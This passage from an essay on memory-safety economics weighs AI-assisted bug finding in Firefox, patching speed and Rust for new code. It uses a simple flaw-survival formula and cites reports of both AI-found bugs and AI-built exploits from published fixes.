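Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and fix flaws, so the estimate has to include this as a sixth method. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of them to that Anthropic model and rates 180 of the 271 as high severity. More than 100 people contributed code. If 100 people had each spent a month on the work, it would have cost about $2.2 million, or 195 bugs per million dollars, excluding the cost of running the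 models. Counting only the high-severity share gives about 130. That is far better than any rewrite or proof of old code, although an attacker could use many of these bugs only in combination with others.

### The case against relying on patches

Galois, which works on formal verification, uses the same 423 bugs to argue for proof in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. It says that attackers need only one good bug, while defenders have to find them all. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues the opposite, that defects are finite and defenders can now find them all.

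A simple formula shows where each is right. If new code adds a flaws a year and each survives for an average of λ years, the expected number present at any time is

S = a · λ

If flaws occur independently, the chance that at least one is present is 1 − e^(−S). New C++ in the core adds 10 memory flaws a year, and Rust would reduce that to 0.5. The table compares Google's average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years with an assumed three months under constant AI scanning.

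| New code in | Flaws survive 2.5 years | Flaws survive 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | 25 flaws, nearly 100% chance of at least one | 2.5 flaws, 92% |
| Rust | 1.25 flaws, 71% | 0.125 flaws, 12% |

Galois is right that faster patching alone still leaves flaws for attackers to find. Mozilla is right that scanning can steadily reduce the number of old flaws, but new C++ code keeps adding more. Neither approach alone gets the chance below 70%, but together they reduce it to 12%. Preventing new flaws therefore matters more as discovery gets faster, and Rust prevents most new memory errors without a proof. Doing the same for logic flaws would require a specification and a proof, or very careful design.

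The three-month lifetime also requires people to install the fixes. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can patch and distribute updates quickly. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists reproducing flaws and drafting fixes among the tasks AI makes cheaper. But Sistany argues that testing, scheduling and customers' upgrades are now the constraint. He cites Verizon data on flaws that attackers were known to be using. Organisations fully fixed 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

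A published fix can also help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that a freely available model used fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to attack six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. Preventing a flaw avoids this risk because no fix is needed, but the estimate does not count that advantage.

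It is too early to tell whether Firefox has few old flaws left to find. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) counts 167 CVEs fixed in the October 27 release, 108 of them high severity. This count can't be compared with earlier ones because Mozilla now gives each memory flaw it finds its own advisory instead of grouping them, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that a different model had found another batch of flaws.

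### New code first

Google's argument for applying prevention to new code first assumes that old code is safer. AI discovery casts some doubt on that, because the decay formula counts only flaws that people found. Mozilla's published examples include bugs that were 15 and 20 years old. In the worst case, the old core still contains all 100 flaws.

A rewrite would then remove 13 flaws per million dollars instead of 1.7, while Rust for new code would still remove 63. Google's ranking therefore holds, but the advantage of using Rust for new code falls from 37 times to 5 times. The ranking would change only if Rust made new code nearly twice as expensive to write, and Google's development data suggest nothing close to that.

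The stronger objection is that new code is only part of the problem. Sistany considers existing software the dominant source of exposure, because attackers can search it now and replacing it would take a decade or more. Mozilla, an early adopter of Rust, says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. The remaining options for the old core in this example are hardened builds and AI-assisted repair, which together cost much less than a rewrite and can start immediately.
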